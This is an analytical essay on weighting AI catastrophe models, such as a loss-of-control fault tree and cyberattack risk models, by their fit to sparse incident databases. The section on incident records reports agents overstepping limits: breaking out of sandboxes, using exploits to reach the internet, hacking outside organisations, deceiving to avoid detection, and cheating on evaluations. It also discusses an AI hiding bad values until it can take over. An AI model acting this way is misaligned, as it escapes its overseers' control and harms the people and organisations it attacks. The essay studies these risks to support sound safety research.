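# Weighting rival models of AI catastrophe by their fit to sparse incident records

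## Models of AI catastrophe and the records they are tested on

A catastrophe model describes how an artificial intelligence (AI) system could come to cause harm on a very large scale. It gives probabilities of events, or can do so once someone supplies the missing numbers. Researchers have built models for loss of control over a highly capable system, for AI-assisted cyberattacks and for other routes to catastrophe, and their probabilities differ widely. Weighting these models means deciding how much to trust each one, and one natural way to do that is to check how well each fits what has happened so far. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the record of AI incidents is short and full of gaps, and the systems involved change every few months. How useful that record is for weighting models is therefore an open question.

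AI researchers disagree widely about the probability of existential catastrophe from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 1,321 researchers' answers to a question about this probability. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. Someone who answered 5% and someone who answered 50% may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about whether safeguards will hold, and the numbers alone don't show which. A model at least lets others see which assumptions are in dispute.

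The record consists of incidents, events in which an AI system caused harm or did something it was not authorised to do. Some incidents are precursors, or near misses, which could have become catastrophes if further steps had gone wrong. Several public databases collect incidents, each with its own rules and gaps.

### Kinds of catastrophe model

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide risk modelling into scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard (a source of risk, such as a dangerous capability) to a harm. Risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They argue that modellers need both, because numbers alone give only a partial picture of the risk and trade-offs cannot be settled with scenarios alone. Existing models combine the two in very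 different proportions.

Narrative threat models consist almost entirely of scenarios that describe, often in detail, who might do what with which capability, without assigning probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, places most of the literature on catastrophic AI risk in this category and observes that methods for assigning probabilities have not kept up with the scenarios. These models cannot be weighted by their fit to incident records, because a model that assigns no probability to any event assigns none to the record either, and the record therefore cannot count for or against it by degrees.

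A fault tree has more structure. Engineers use fault trees to work backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that would produce it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for loss of control and named it ASI-PATH. It concerns an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, and six conditions must all hold before the catastrophe at the top of the tree occurs:

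1. Superintelligence is possible by way of an AI that repeatedly improves itself.
2. People build such a "seed" AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum treated every condition as either true or false, because they thought the probabilities too uncertain to supply without much more research. They were also unsure of some of the logic. Four kinds of safety measure might go into the seed AI, and they marked the gate joining them "AND/OR?" because they did not know whether all four had to fail before the AI's goals became unsafe or whether one failure was enough. If each measure independently had a 50% chance of failing, the probability of unsafe goals would be 6% if all four had to fail and 94% if one failure was enough.

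Scenario-based estimation starts from the numbers that a decision would need. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events by the probability that the sequence runs to its end and by the harm if it does. Suppose criminals attempt 40 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is then $4 million a year. If the inputs are distributions instead of single numbers, the output is a probability, such as an X% chance of more than $Y in annual damage. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For seven of them, estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. They also advise against using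 the exact numbers for decisions yet, which is sensible but leaves little else in the model to test.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) estimates likelihood more coarsely, in bands that span orders of magnitude. Bands that wide reflect how little is known, but they are also very hard to contradict with a short incident record.

Multiplying probabilities in this way assumes that they are independent. Most current models make this assumption about their parameters, but the workshop participants thought it was rarely justified, because a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Five steps that each have a probability of one half will all succeed 3% of the time if they are independent, but 50% of the time if they succeed or fail together. Two modellers who agree on the probability of each step could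 therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of 16.

Bayesian networks are one answer to that problem. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probability that a variable is in some state depends on the states of the variables that point to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to set risk thresholds, the points at which a risk counts as intolerable. AI companies mostly set theirs as yes-or-no cut-offs on capability, whereas a network would give a probability of harm that changes as evidence comes in. Where data are thin, an expert's opinion can be treated as a sample of data, with a larger sample size for a more confident expert. Someone has to supply the conditional probabilities, and a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs 1,024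 of them. A standard network also cannot represent feedback loops, so it fits badly where attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

### Why rivals need weights, and the circle in validation

Not all of these models compete. The cyber models are about economic damage and ASI-PATH is about losing control of a superintelligence, so they could both be right. When two models describe different ways for things to go wrong, their risks should be added together, without double counting. Models are rivals only when they give different probabilities to the same event, so the event has to be defined first. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damages.

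Once there are real rival models, some weighting is hard to avoid. A regulator who picks one model gives it a weight of one and the rest zero. A regulator who takes a plain average weights them all equally, which favours whichever school of thought has submitted the most versions of its model. If every model ranks one safeguard above another, choosing between the two may not require weights, as the workshop participants rightly emphasised. But weights matter when setting a threshold or an insurance premium, because these depend on the size of the estimated risk.

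Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at the workshop that the field should expect to need several models and should count this as an advantage. One reason is that a model that is good for detecting whether a system has crossed a threshold may be poor for identifying which safeguard helps most. The other is that, under deep uncertainty, comparing models with different assumptions shows which assumptions most affect the answer. They point to Bayesian model averaging as a way to combine the models. It weights each model by its prior weight (how much it was trusted before anyone looked at the record) times its likelihood (the probability it gave to the observed record). Climate scientists and epidemiologists use the method, and in weather forecasting it has produced well-calibrated probabilities with narrower intervals than the raw collection of forecasts.

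The comparison with weather is less reassuring than it looks, because weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right and have done so many thousands of times. AI modellers cannot do the same, according to the workshop paper. The standard way to establish that a risk model is accurate is retrospective validation, which tests its predictions against observed outcomes. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred, and near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. Waiting for the catastrophes would defeat the purpose of the models, which is to help prevent them. The workshop participants did not find a solution to this problem.

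They did suggest partial checks. Modellers can vary the inputs and see whether the output changes greatly. They can also test single components experimentally, for example by measuring how much better novice hackers do with an AI system than without one and comparing the result with the model's figure. These checks are worth doing, but a model can pass them all and still get the yearly rate of catastrophe wrong.

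Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than one might hope. In the workshop paper, similar estimates are grounds for more confidence, at least where the models rest on different assumptions. That condition is hard to meet. All nine cyber models, for example, draw on the same two benchmarks, and models with shared inputs tend to produce similar estimates whether or not those estimates are right.

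The absence of a catastrophe is also evidence for comparing models. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. Similarly, after enough years without a catastrophe, a model that predicts one every two years should lose some weight to a model that predicts one every fifty. Precursors may provide more evidence if a model also predicts how often they should occur. This comparison ranks the available models but falls far short of validating them, because the least bad model will still receive most of the weight even if all of them are bad.

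There is a more basic objection to using incidents at all. Murray and colleagues consider AI incident reports too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, and add that existing reports may provide little information about how new systems behave. The scarcity may ease with time, but the second problem will remain because there will always be newer systems.

Perhaps for these reasons, nobody seems to have weighted rival models of AI catastrophe by their fit to incident data. A search in autumn 2026 found no published attempt. The nearest precedent, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017), uses no incidents. It puts illustrative numbers into ASI-PATH to represent the views of Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. Bostrom holds that an AI with bad values may behave well until it is strong enough to take over, while Goertzel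 expects it to reveal those values before then. They also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI values that humans would want, and whether an AI might arrive at such values by itself. The paper turns these positions into probabilities for three of ASI-PATH's six conditions and sets the other three probabilities to one.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
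| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.1 | |

The weights in the last column reflect how plausible Baum and colleagues found each argument. With those weights the combined probability is about 0.25, and with equal weights it is 0.26. The two results are close because the weights lean towards Goertzel on two conditions and towards Bostrom on the third, and the effects happen to nearly cancel. Putting full weight on one man instead of the other changes the probability by a factor of five. Baum and colleagues combined the two positions condition by condition, whereas a plain average of the two final probabilities would have been 0.31. They call their estimates tentative and the 0.25 a likely overestimate. Replacing their judgement of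 the arguments with a judgement of fit to a record requires a few ideas from statistics.

### Rates, likelihoods and Bayes factors

A rate is the expected number of events per year, so twelve incidents in four years suggest a rate of three a year. Exposure is the amount of AI use during which an incident could have happened. If the twelve incidents arose over six million hours of use, the rate per unit of use is two per million hours. Doubling use would then double the expected count, even if the systems became no more dangerous.

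The Poisson distribution turns an expected number of events into a probability for each possible count. It applies when events occur independently of one another. Write m for the expected number over the whole record. The probability of exactly k events is then

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). For a rate of 0.25 a year over four years, m is 1. The formula gives a 37% chance of no event, 37% for exactly one, 18% for two and 8% for more than two. So an empty record is unsurprising even when the expected number is one. Clusters spoil the calculation: if a single flawed system runs in a thousand places, a thousand failures may amount to one event.

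If the four years passed without an event, the probability of that record under a model with m = 1 is 0.37, which is the model's likelihood. A rival with m = 3 has a likelihood of 0.05. Neither figure is the probability that the model is true. The ratio of the two likelihoods, called the Bayes factor, is 7.4, and multiplying the prior odds between the models by it gives the updated odds. Someone who began at even odds should now favour the first model by 7.4 to 1. Someone who began at 20 to 1 against it should still be at nearly 3 to 1 against. Both used the same record, but it is so short that their starting odds still determine which model each favours.

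All this assumes that the rate is stationary, meaning constant over time. A total of 12 incidents in four years fits a constant rate of three a year, but it fits equally well with a rate that doubles annually, from 0.8 to 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4. In the fifth year, we would expect 3 incidents at the constant rate and 12.8 at the doubling rate.

### The three-model example

The calculations use an invented example. Three modellers share a definition of catastrophe but disagree about how often to expect one. Their models are called Low, Middle and High.

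| Model | Catastrophes a year | Average wait | Expected number in four years | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.02 | 50 years | 0.08 | 1/3 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 10 years | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| High | 0.5 | 2 years | 2 | 1/3 |

The equal prior weights reflect having no reason to prefer one model to another before looking at the four-year record. Initially, we assume that the record misses no events, that events follow a Poisson distribution, and that each of the three rates is constant over time. These assumptions are all generous for AI.

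Under the prior weights, the combined rate is about 0.21 catastrophes a year, and High accounts for four fifths of it. If the record changes the weight on High, the combined rate will therefore change substantially, while moving weight between Low and Middle will hardly affect it.

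## What incident records count and what they miss

Every AI incident record is far from complete, unlike the one assumed in the three-model example. Four public collections are in common use, and their definitions of an incident differ, so anyone who tests a catastrophe model against "the record" has to say which one they used.

### Four records and their entry rules

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018 because aviation and nuclear power kept systematic records of their failures and AI developers did not. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a second collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A third, MIT's tracker, sorts incidents by cause and severity. The fourth, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks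 on their own. It comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what such systems can do. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the entry rules and sizes of the AIID and the OECD monitor as of spring 2026.

| Record | What it admits | How entries get in | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system is implicated | People submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors review them | 1,460 incidents |
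| OECD monitor | Incidents, in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have | Language models classify clusters of news articles | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| MIT tracker | Whatever AIID admits | A language model classifies AIID's entries | Same incidents as AIID |
| METR's list | Agents taking steps clearly against their users' intentions | METR's own tests, company publications and private reports from companies | 44 incidents (June 2026) |

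The MIT tracker adds no incidents of its own, so a catastrophe model that fits both AIID and the tracker has passed only one test. The tracker is useful for seeing what AIID contains. According to MIT, about half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, and the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Deepfake scams are serious, but their number has little bearing on how soon people might lose control of a superintelligence. AIID's total is therefore a poor test of ASI-PATH, because it largely counts fake videos and voices.

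AIID also depends on few people. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most of them submit what they happen to come across in the news. Human editors check each submission, which maintains quality but slows additions to the database.

The OECD monitor, by contrast, overcounts. It logged 435 incidents in January 2026, more than AIID recorded for all of 2025. It processes news in four-day windows, so an article that appears weeks after an event can be logged as a second incident. It also counts general articles about a type of harm as incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm among American users or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

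METR's list is the most relevant of the four for models of loss of control. It scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Examples of overreach in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) include breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and using exploits to reach the internet. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. No agent took effective steps to disable its monitors or erase the evidence from its logs. The list still had 44 incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into another company that summer, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

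METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other 2 anonymously. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which are reports about its models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Nearly half the list therefore comes from Anthropic's publications, which probably reflects how much the company publishes more than how badly its agents behave. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld incidents much more severe than any on the list.

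### Yearly counts and late entries

The most quoted yearly figures come from AIID through the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Stanford HAI, 2025) reports 233 incidents in 2024, 56.4% more than the year before. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports 362 in 2025. The 56.4% increase implies 149 incidents in 2023, the number Williams and Scurrell (2026) give in *The Watchtower Imperative*.

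The AI Incident Database (AIID) keeps adding incidents to past years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gave 123 incidents for 2023, and within a year that count had grown by 21%. The count for 2024 has also grown. By July 2025, The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) could report 265 incidents for that year, although the latest AI Index still uses 233.

Late entries distort growth rates because the newest year has had the least time to receive them. The 56.4% rise compares the first count for 2024 with a count for 2023 that had grown for an extra year. Comparing first counts, 123 and 233, gives a rise of 89%. The 2025 figure of 362 is 55% above the first count for 2024 (233) and 37% above the later count (265). The 55% figure is fairer because 362 is also a first count. If the 2025 count grows in the same proportion as the 2023 count did, it will reach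 about 440, and any model scored against 362 will need to be scored again.

### What a count is made of

Even a complete count wouldn't measure how dangerous AI systems are. The number of incidents that a database should expect to hold is a product of three things:

expected count = exposure × harm rate per use × reporting fraction

The reporting fraction is the share of incidents that reach the record. The count rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, a factor of 1.55. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024 and the reporting fraction held steady, harm per use fell by 22%, since 1.55 divided by 2 is 0.78. If the reporting fraction also rose by half, harm per use fell by 48%. If neither use nor the reporting fraction changed, harm per use rose by 55%. The two counts are equally consistent with all three cases. Stanford HAI thought that the rise in 2024 probably reflected wider use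 and greater public awareness, and that people might also be reporting more often.

Mengesha and colleagues describe the reporting fraction as the result of six filters. The harm has to be detectable. Someone has to recognise that AI caused it and make a record of it, and that record has to reach a person who reports it. The report then has to reach the database and fall within its scope. If four in five incidents pass each filter, only about a quarter pass all six. Some kinds of incident are much more likely to pass than others. A shocking reply from an American chatbot goes viral within hours, but a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear in any database.

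The reporting fraction can determine which of two models the record supports. Suppose the expected number of severe incidents over some period is 2 under one model and 6 under a rival, and the database holds 2. If every incident reaches the database, the Poisson probability of this record is 0.27 under the first model and 0.045 under the second, a Bayes factor of about 6 to 1 for the first.

Now suppose that only a third of severe incidents reach the database. If each has the same independent chance of being recorded, the recorded count still follows a Poisson distribution, with a third of the original mean. The models now expect 0.67 and 2 recorded incidents. The record has a probability of 0.11 under the first model and 0.27 under the second, so it now favours the second by about 2.4 to 1, though only the reporting assumption has changed. The record favours the second model whenever the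 reporting fraction is below 55%, and nobody knows that fraction for severe AI incidents anywhere near that precisely. If full reporting and one-third reporting are considered equally likely, averaging each model's likelihoods over the two cases gives a ratio of 1.2 to 1, which is very weak evidence for the first model.

Catastrophes are much harder to overlook than ordinary incidents, but people may still not learn that AI had a part in one, for instance if attackers used AI to write their code and were never caught. In the three-model example, four years without a recorded catastrophe favour Low over High by a Bayes factor of about 7 if people recognise AI's part in every catastrophe it contributes to, but only 2.6 if they recognise it in half of them.

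### Two attempts to separate the factors

Two papers from 2026 try to pull the three factors apart. Both borrow from epidemiology, whose practitioners are used to incomplete case reports.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots respond badly when American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, a number nobody publishes. OpenAI had said that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published figures on how often its models respond in undesired ways. Mengesha and colleagues combined these figures with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots. They estimated that there were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, of which about 2.4 million went badly, and 12 million in 2025, of which about 4 million went badly. Exposure tripled while harm rose by a factor of 1.7, so harm per conversation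 fell by a little under half.

AIID held 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. Exposure accounts for a factor of 3 and harm per conversation for a factor of 0.56, which leaves a factor of 3.6 for the reporting fraction. On these estimates, chatbots were becoming safer per conversation, although a reader who saw only the entries would have thought they were becoming far more dangerous. The 3.6 is very rough, because some of the entries describe safety tests or a general problem instead of a single event, and most bad conversations leave no trace outside the chat.

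The other inputs are rough too, since they rest on the assumption that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. Allowing for errors in these inputs, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 58.6% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 9.8% probability that both rose. The remaining 31.6% was inconclusive.

Their method produced no result for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Attackers do not disclose how often they try, and failed attacks go unreported, so there is no good way to estimate exposure. This is unfortunate because the most detailed quantitative catastrophe models are about cyberattacks.

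*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the AI Incident Database (AIID) against a better record, California's reports on self-driving car tests. Companies that test these cars on public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year, or face penalties. The fraction of collisions reported should therefore be high, and exposure is known from the mileage.

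Abraham and colleagues sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". They did this once with AIID's self-driving incidents and once with the state's collision reports. The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. The monthly counts were barely correlated (r = 0.123), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting produced no significant correlation either. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, though the dates it states, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74.)

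This is a poor result for AIID in one of the few areas where its record can be checked. Part of the reason is that AIID never had more than 4 self-driving incidents in a month, while the state's reports ran as high as 22. Such small numbers are hard to sort reliably into six phases. AIID might do better on fatal crashes alone, since journalists rarely miss those and rarely cover minor ones. But a modeller who uses monthly changes in AIID's counts to choose between models has little reason to think the real frequency of harm changed with them.

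The raw number of incidents was flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles fell, though not by a statistically significant amount. No official body records a measure of exposure like mileage for deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight software projects as a stand-in and adjusted for media attention using Google searches. The adjusted series jumped in March 2022, whereas the raw count did not surge until 2023. The same prediction of when the jump would happen could therefore be right or a year off, depending on a debatable choice of denominator.

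They conclude that interpreting the counts requires knowledge of the industry. They used AIID's entries to identify the robotaxi company Cruise's arrival on California's roads in 2022 and its exit in 2023. Both events were well known by the time they wrote, so this was a weak test of what experts could do without hindsight.

Reporting delays also differ by subject. The average delay was 170 days for self-driving incidents, while the median was one day for deepfakes since 2021. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but a gap that wide means the latest six months of the record will be much less complete for self-driving incidents than for deepfakes. A model that predicts few self-driving incidents will therefore fit those months well at first, but its fit may worsen as late reports arrive.

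### Why companies report, and when

Companies know the most about their own failures and have good reasons to keep quiet about them. McGregor points out that a plaintiff's lawyer would like to obtain a frank written account of how a product hurt someone. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar suits pending. Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information, but they do not call these incidents.

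A company can more easily keep quiet about an incident when its rivals are also keeping quiet. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had autonomously hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder reported that METR responded by calling for independent investigations of such incidents, with outside experts able to run the models involved. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The timing does not prove that one disclosure caused the other, but a rival's accident gives a company an obvious reason to search its old logs, and the second company to disclose probably has less to lose than the first.

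The Poisson calculation assumes that incidents enter the record independently. If one disclosure prompts others, several incidents, including old ones, enter the record together and create the appearance of a surge that may not have happened. Dating incidents by when they occurred, instead of when someone announced them, removes part of any false surge, but earlier incidents that no company has looked for are still missing.

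Reporting laws have a longer-lasting effect on the fraction of incidents that get reported. The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems and general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The EU has since postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). California's Senate Bill 53 covers only a handful of frontier developers, and only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act is similarly narrow and takes effect in January 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with reporting rules specific to AI. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would open a path to federal reporting.

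Suppose that 12 severe incidents happen every year and a quarter of them reach the record, for a count of 3. If a new law raises the share to three quarters, the count rises to 9, and a model that predicted a tripling of harm will seem to fit well even though the number of incidents has not changed. Researchers can correct for this by estimating separate reporting fractions for the years before and after the law. In practice the public count may hardly move, because none of these three laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. Regulators could then have a much better record for weighting models than the researchers who build the models.

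### Test runs with a known denominator

Testers know how many times they ran a system, so they can estimate how often it misbehaves. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported unwanted behaviour in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2% (95% interval roughly 4% to 15%). No incident database supports such an estimate, because none records the uses in which nothing went wrong.

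The 8.2% applies only to the system AISI tested, with the tasks, tools and safeguards used in that test. Estimating yearly incidents from it requires knowing how often ordinary use resembles those conditions. Out of a million real uses, the expected number of incidents is about 8 if one in 10,000 resembles the test, and about 820 if one in 100 does. The 10 in 122 is therefore a direct check only on catastrophe models that predict behaviour in a test, not on those that predict incidents per year.

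Even testers' incident lists can't always be used to estimate rates. METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its evaluations and put 18 incidents on its list, choosing those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. The list shows what agents are capable of, but not how often they do it.

### Catastrophes that would leave no observers

Some events would be missing from every record because nobody would be left to keep one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people underestimate the risk of such events for this reason. ("Anthropic" here means "to do with observers" and does not refer to the company.) They were writing about asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars.

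Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happened during some stretch of the past, and Q the probability that there would still be people today if it had. Among the possible histories that have people in them today, the share that include the catastrophe is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, people who judged the risk by how often such catastrophes appear in their own past would put it at about 9% on average. The true figure is 50%, so their estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, that factor grows without limit and the past appears free of such catastrophes.

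Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), argues that there is no such bias. The case against it is clearest when we compare two hypotheses about the risk instead of fixing P in advance. Suppose extinction had a 1% chance on each of 1,000 planets and a 90% chance on each of another 1,000. People survive on about 990 of the first kind and 100 of the second. All the survivors look back on the same clean history, and about 91% of them live on the safer kind of planet, so those who infer that their planet is probably safe are usually right. The Bayes factor is 0.99 divided by 0.1, or 9.9, the same as for an outsider who watches a single planet survive.

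A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that people on a dangerous planet could not have observed their own extinction, so their survival should not surprise them and is no evidence of how dangerous the planet is. The dispute is about whether our own existence counts as evidence or must be assumed before we weigh any. The critics' position seems stronger. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a large firing squad and every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed being dead either, but would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose.

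The catastrophe in a model like ASI-PATH might kill everyone. Continued survival is ordinary evidence against such a model unless the anthropic shadow is real, in which case survival cannot count against it.

Either way, survivorship bias barely affects the record of catastrophes that most people would survive. With P still at 0.5 and Q at 0.99, the formula puts the underestimate at half a percent. An AI-assisted attack that killed 10,000 people would leave more than eight billion others to record it.

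## Getting testable predictions from a catastrophe model

Even a complete record can test a model only if the model's builders wrote down beforehand what they expected the record to contain. This was easy in the three-model example because Low, Middle and High are only yearly rates. Most real models describe how a catastrophe would unfold, so someone has to work out what they imply for the coming year's incidents.

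A testable prediction specifies the kind of incident, the severity, the period and the database, and gives a probability for every possible count. For example, a modeller could predict that the number of serious containment failures recorded in a given database in 2027 will follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, rather than just that failures will become more common. The count should then fall between 5 and 15 about 92% of the time, so a count of 25 would be strong evidence against the prediction. Modellers also have to state what fraction of incidents they assumed would be reported, since otherwise they can blame any low count on missing reports.

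### What the cyber models let a record check

Murray and colleagues come closest to supplying such predictions. Their method has six steps, which they have applied in detail only to cyberattacks:

1. Choose the scenarios. An attack has an attacker, a target and a method. Crossing the standard categories gives 560 combinations, and the cyber application covers nine scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The steps of an attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics, and the attacker has to succeed at every step in the scenario.
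3. Estimate the four factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability. The cyber models use Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of 40 hacking tasks.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could do every task up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing values from the experts' ranges many times over, to get a distribution for yearly damage.

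An incident record bears mainly on the quantities in step 2.

| Quantity | What could check it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Security firms' tracking of criminal groups | Groups hide their size and structure |
| Attempts per attacker | Attack logs of large companies | Many failed attempts go unnoticed |
| Chance of success at each step | Investigations of where attacks stopped | Needs failures as well as successes |
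| Damage per success | Insurance claims and company accounts | Victims protect their reputations |
| Successful attacks a year | Incident databases | Unknown reporting fraction |

The last row is the product of the first three. If 100 attackers each try four times a year and 5% of attempts succeed, there are 20 successful attacks a year. There are also 20 if each attacker tries eight times and 2.5% of attempts succeed. A database that records 20 attacks fits both versions equally well, although they differ on whether AI makes attackers busier or more skilful.

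Telling the models apart requires a count of failures, and Murray and colleagues found little public data of that kind. Security firms and companies such as Google and Microsoft see many more attempts than the public does, and might notice the largest effects. For instance, one of the cyber models predicts a substantial rise in double-extortion ransomware per attacker once AI can do every BountyBench task. In double extortion, criminals both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. The prediction names an event and a trigger, which most catastrophe models don't do. But "substantial" is no easier to refute than "significantly", a word Murray and colleagues object to in qualitative models, so no one can score the prediction until it includes a number for the size of the rise.

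A test also needs a record of what AI could do at the time. The cyber models make conditional predictions, of the form "if AI can do this task, attacks will rise by that much", and both AI capabilities and attack levels keep changing. Murray and colleagues advise anyone who attempts such a test to note the best open and closed AI systems at each date, since attackers use both.

Even then, a failed prediction would be hard to interpret. The cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, and they leave out most of the ways defenders might respond. If attacks rise less than predicted, the experts may have been wrong or the safeguards may have worked. Murray and colleagues say their results are illustrations, not forecasts, so anyone who wants to score the models must first add assumptions about safeguards and defence.

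The application contains one pair of rival sets of estimates that an incident record could separate. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for ransomware attacks on smaller firms, and language models playing the part of experts estimated the same scenario. The language models' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of the other factors (attackers, attempts and damage) were up to 70% lower, and the two predicted increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Data on attack counts and losses would therefore distinguish between the two sets, but data on which steps fail would hardly help.

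Murray and colleagues also plan to register predictions before uplift studies, which compare people working with and without an AI system. They expect this to be the least noisy test available. It is probably the best place to start, but a laboratory study can only measure how much AI helps an attacker, not how many people will attack.

### Precursors and escalation

Cyberattacks at least happen often. A model of a much rarer event needs something more frequent to predict, and precursors are the obvious candidate. Write q for the escalation probability, the chance that a precursor develops into a catastrophe. In a year with n precursors, the expected number of catastrophes is n × q. Averaging over many years replaces n with the precursor rate, which gives

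catastrophe rate = precursor rate × escalation probability

The formula holds only if every catastrophe starts as a type of precursor that modellers count. Catastrophes without such a precursor need a separate term.

Two models can both predict an average of 10 precursors a year but differ in the probability that a precursor escalates to catastrophe. In one model, Robust, that probability is 0.001, which implies a catastrophe every 100 years on average. In the other, Fragile, it is 0.05, which implies one every two years, the same rate as High in the three-model example. The number of precursors in a year cannot distinguish the models, because both assign the same probability to any given count, whether 4 or 14, and the Bayes factor is therefore exactly 1.

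Whether each precursor escalates does provide some evidence. If ten precursors occur and none escalates, the probability of that outcome is 0.999^10, or 0.99, under Robust and 0.95^10, or 0.60, under Fragile, so the Bayes factor is 1.7 to 1 for Robust. This is only slightly more evidence than a year without a catastrophe provides when precursors aren't counted. The expected number of catastrophes in a year is 0.01 under Robust and 0.5 under Fragile, so a year with none favours Robust by 1.6 to 1.

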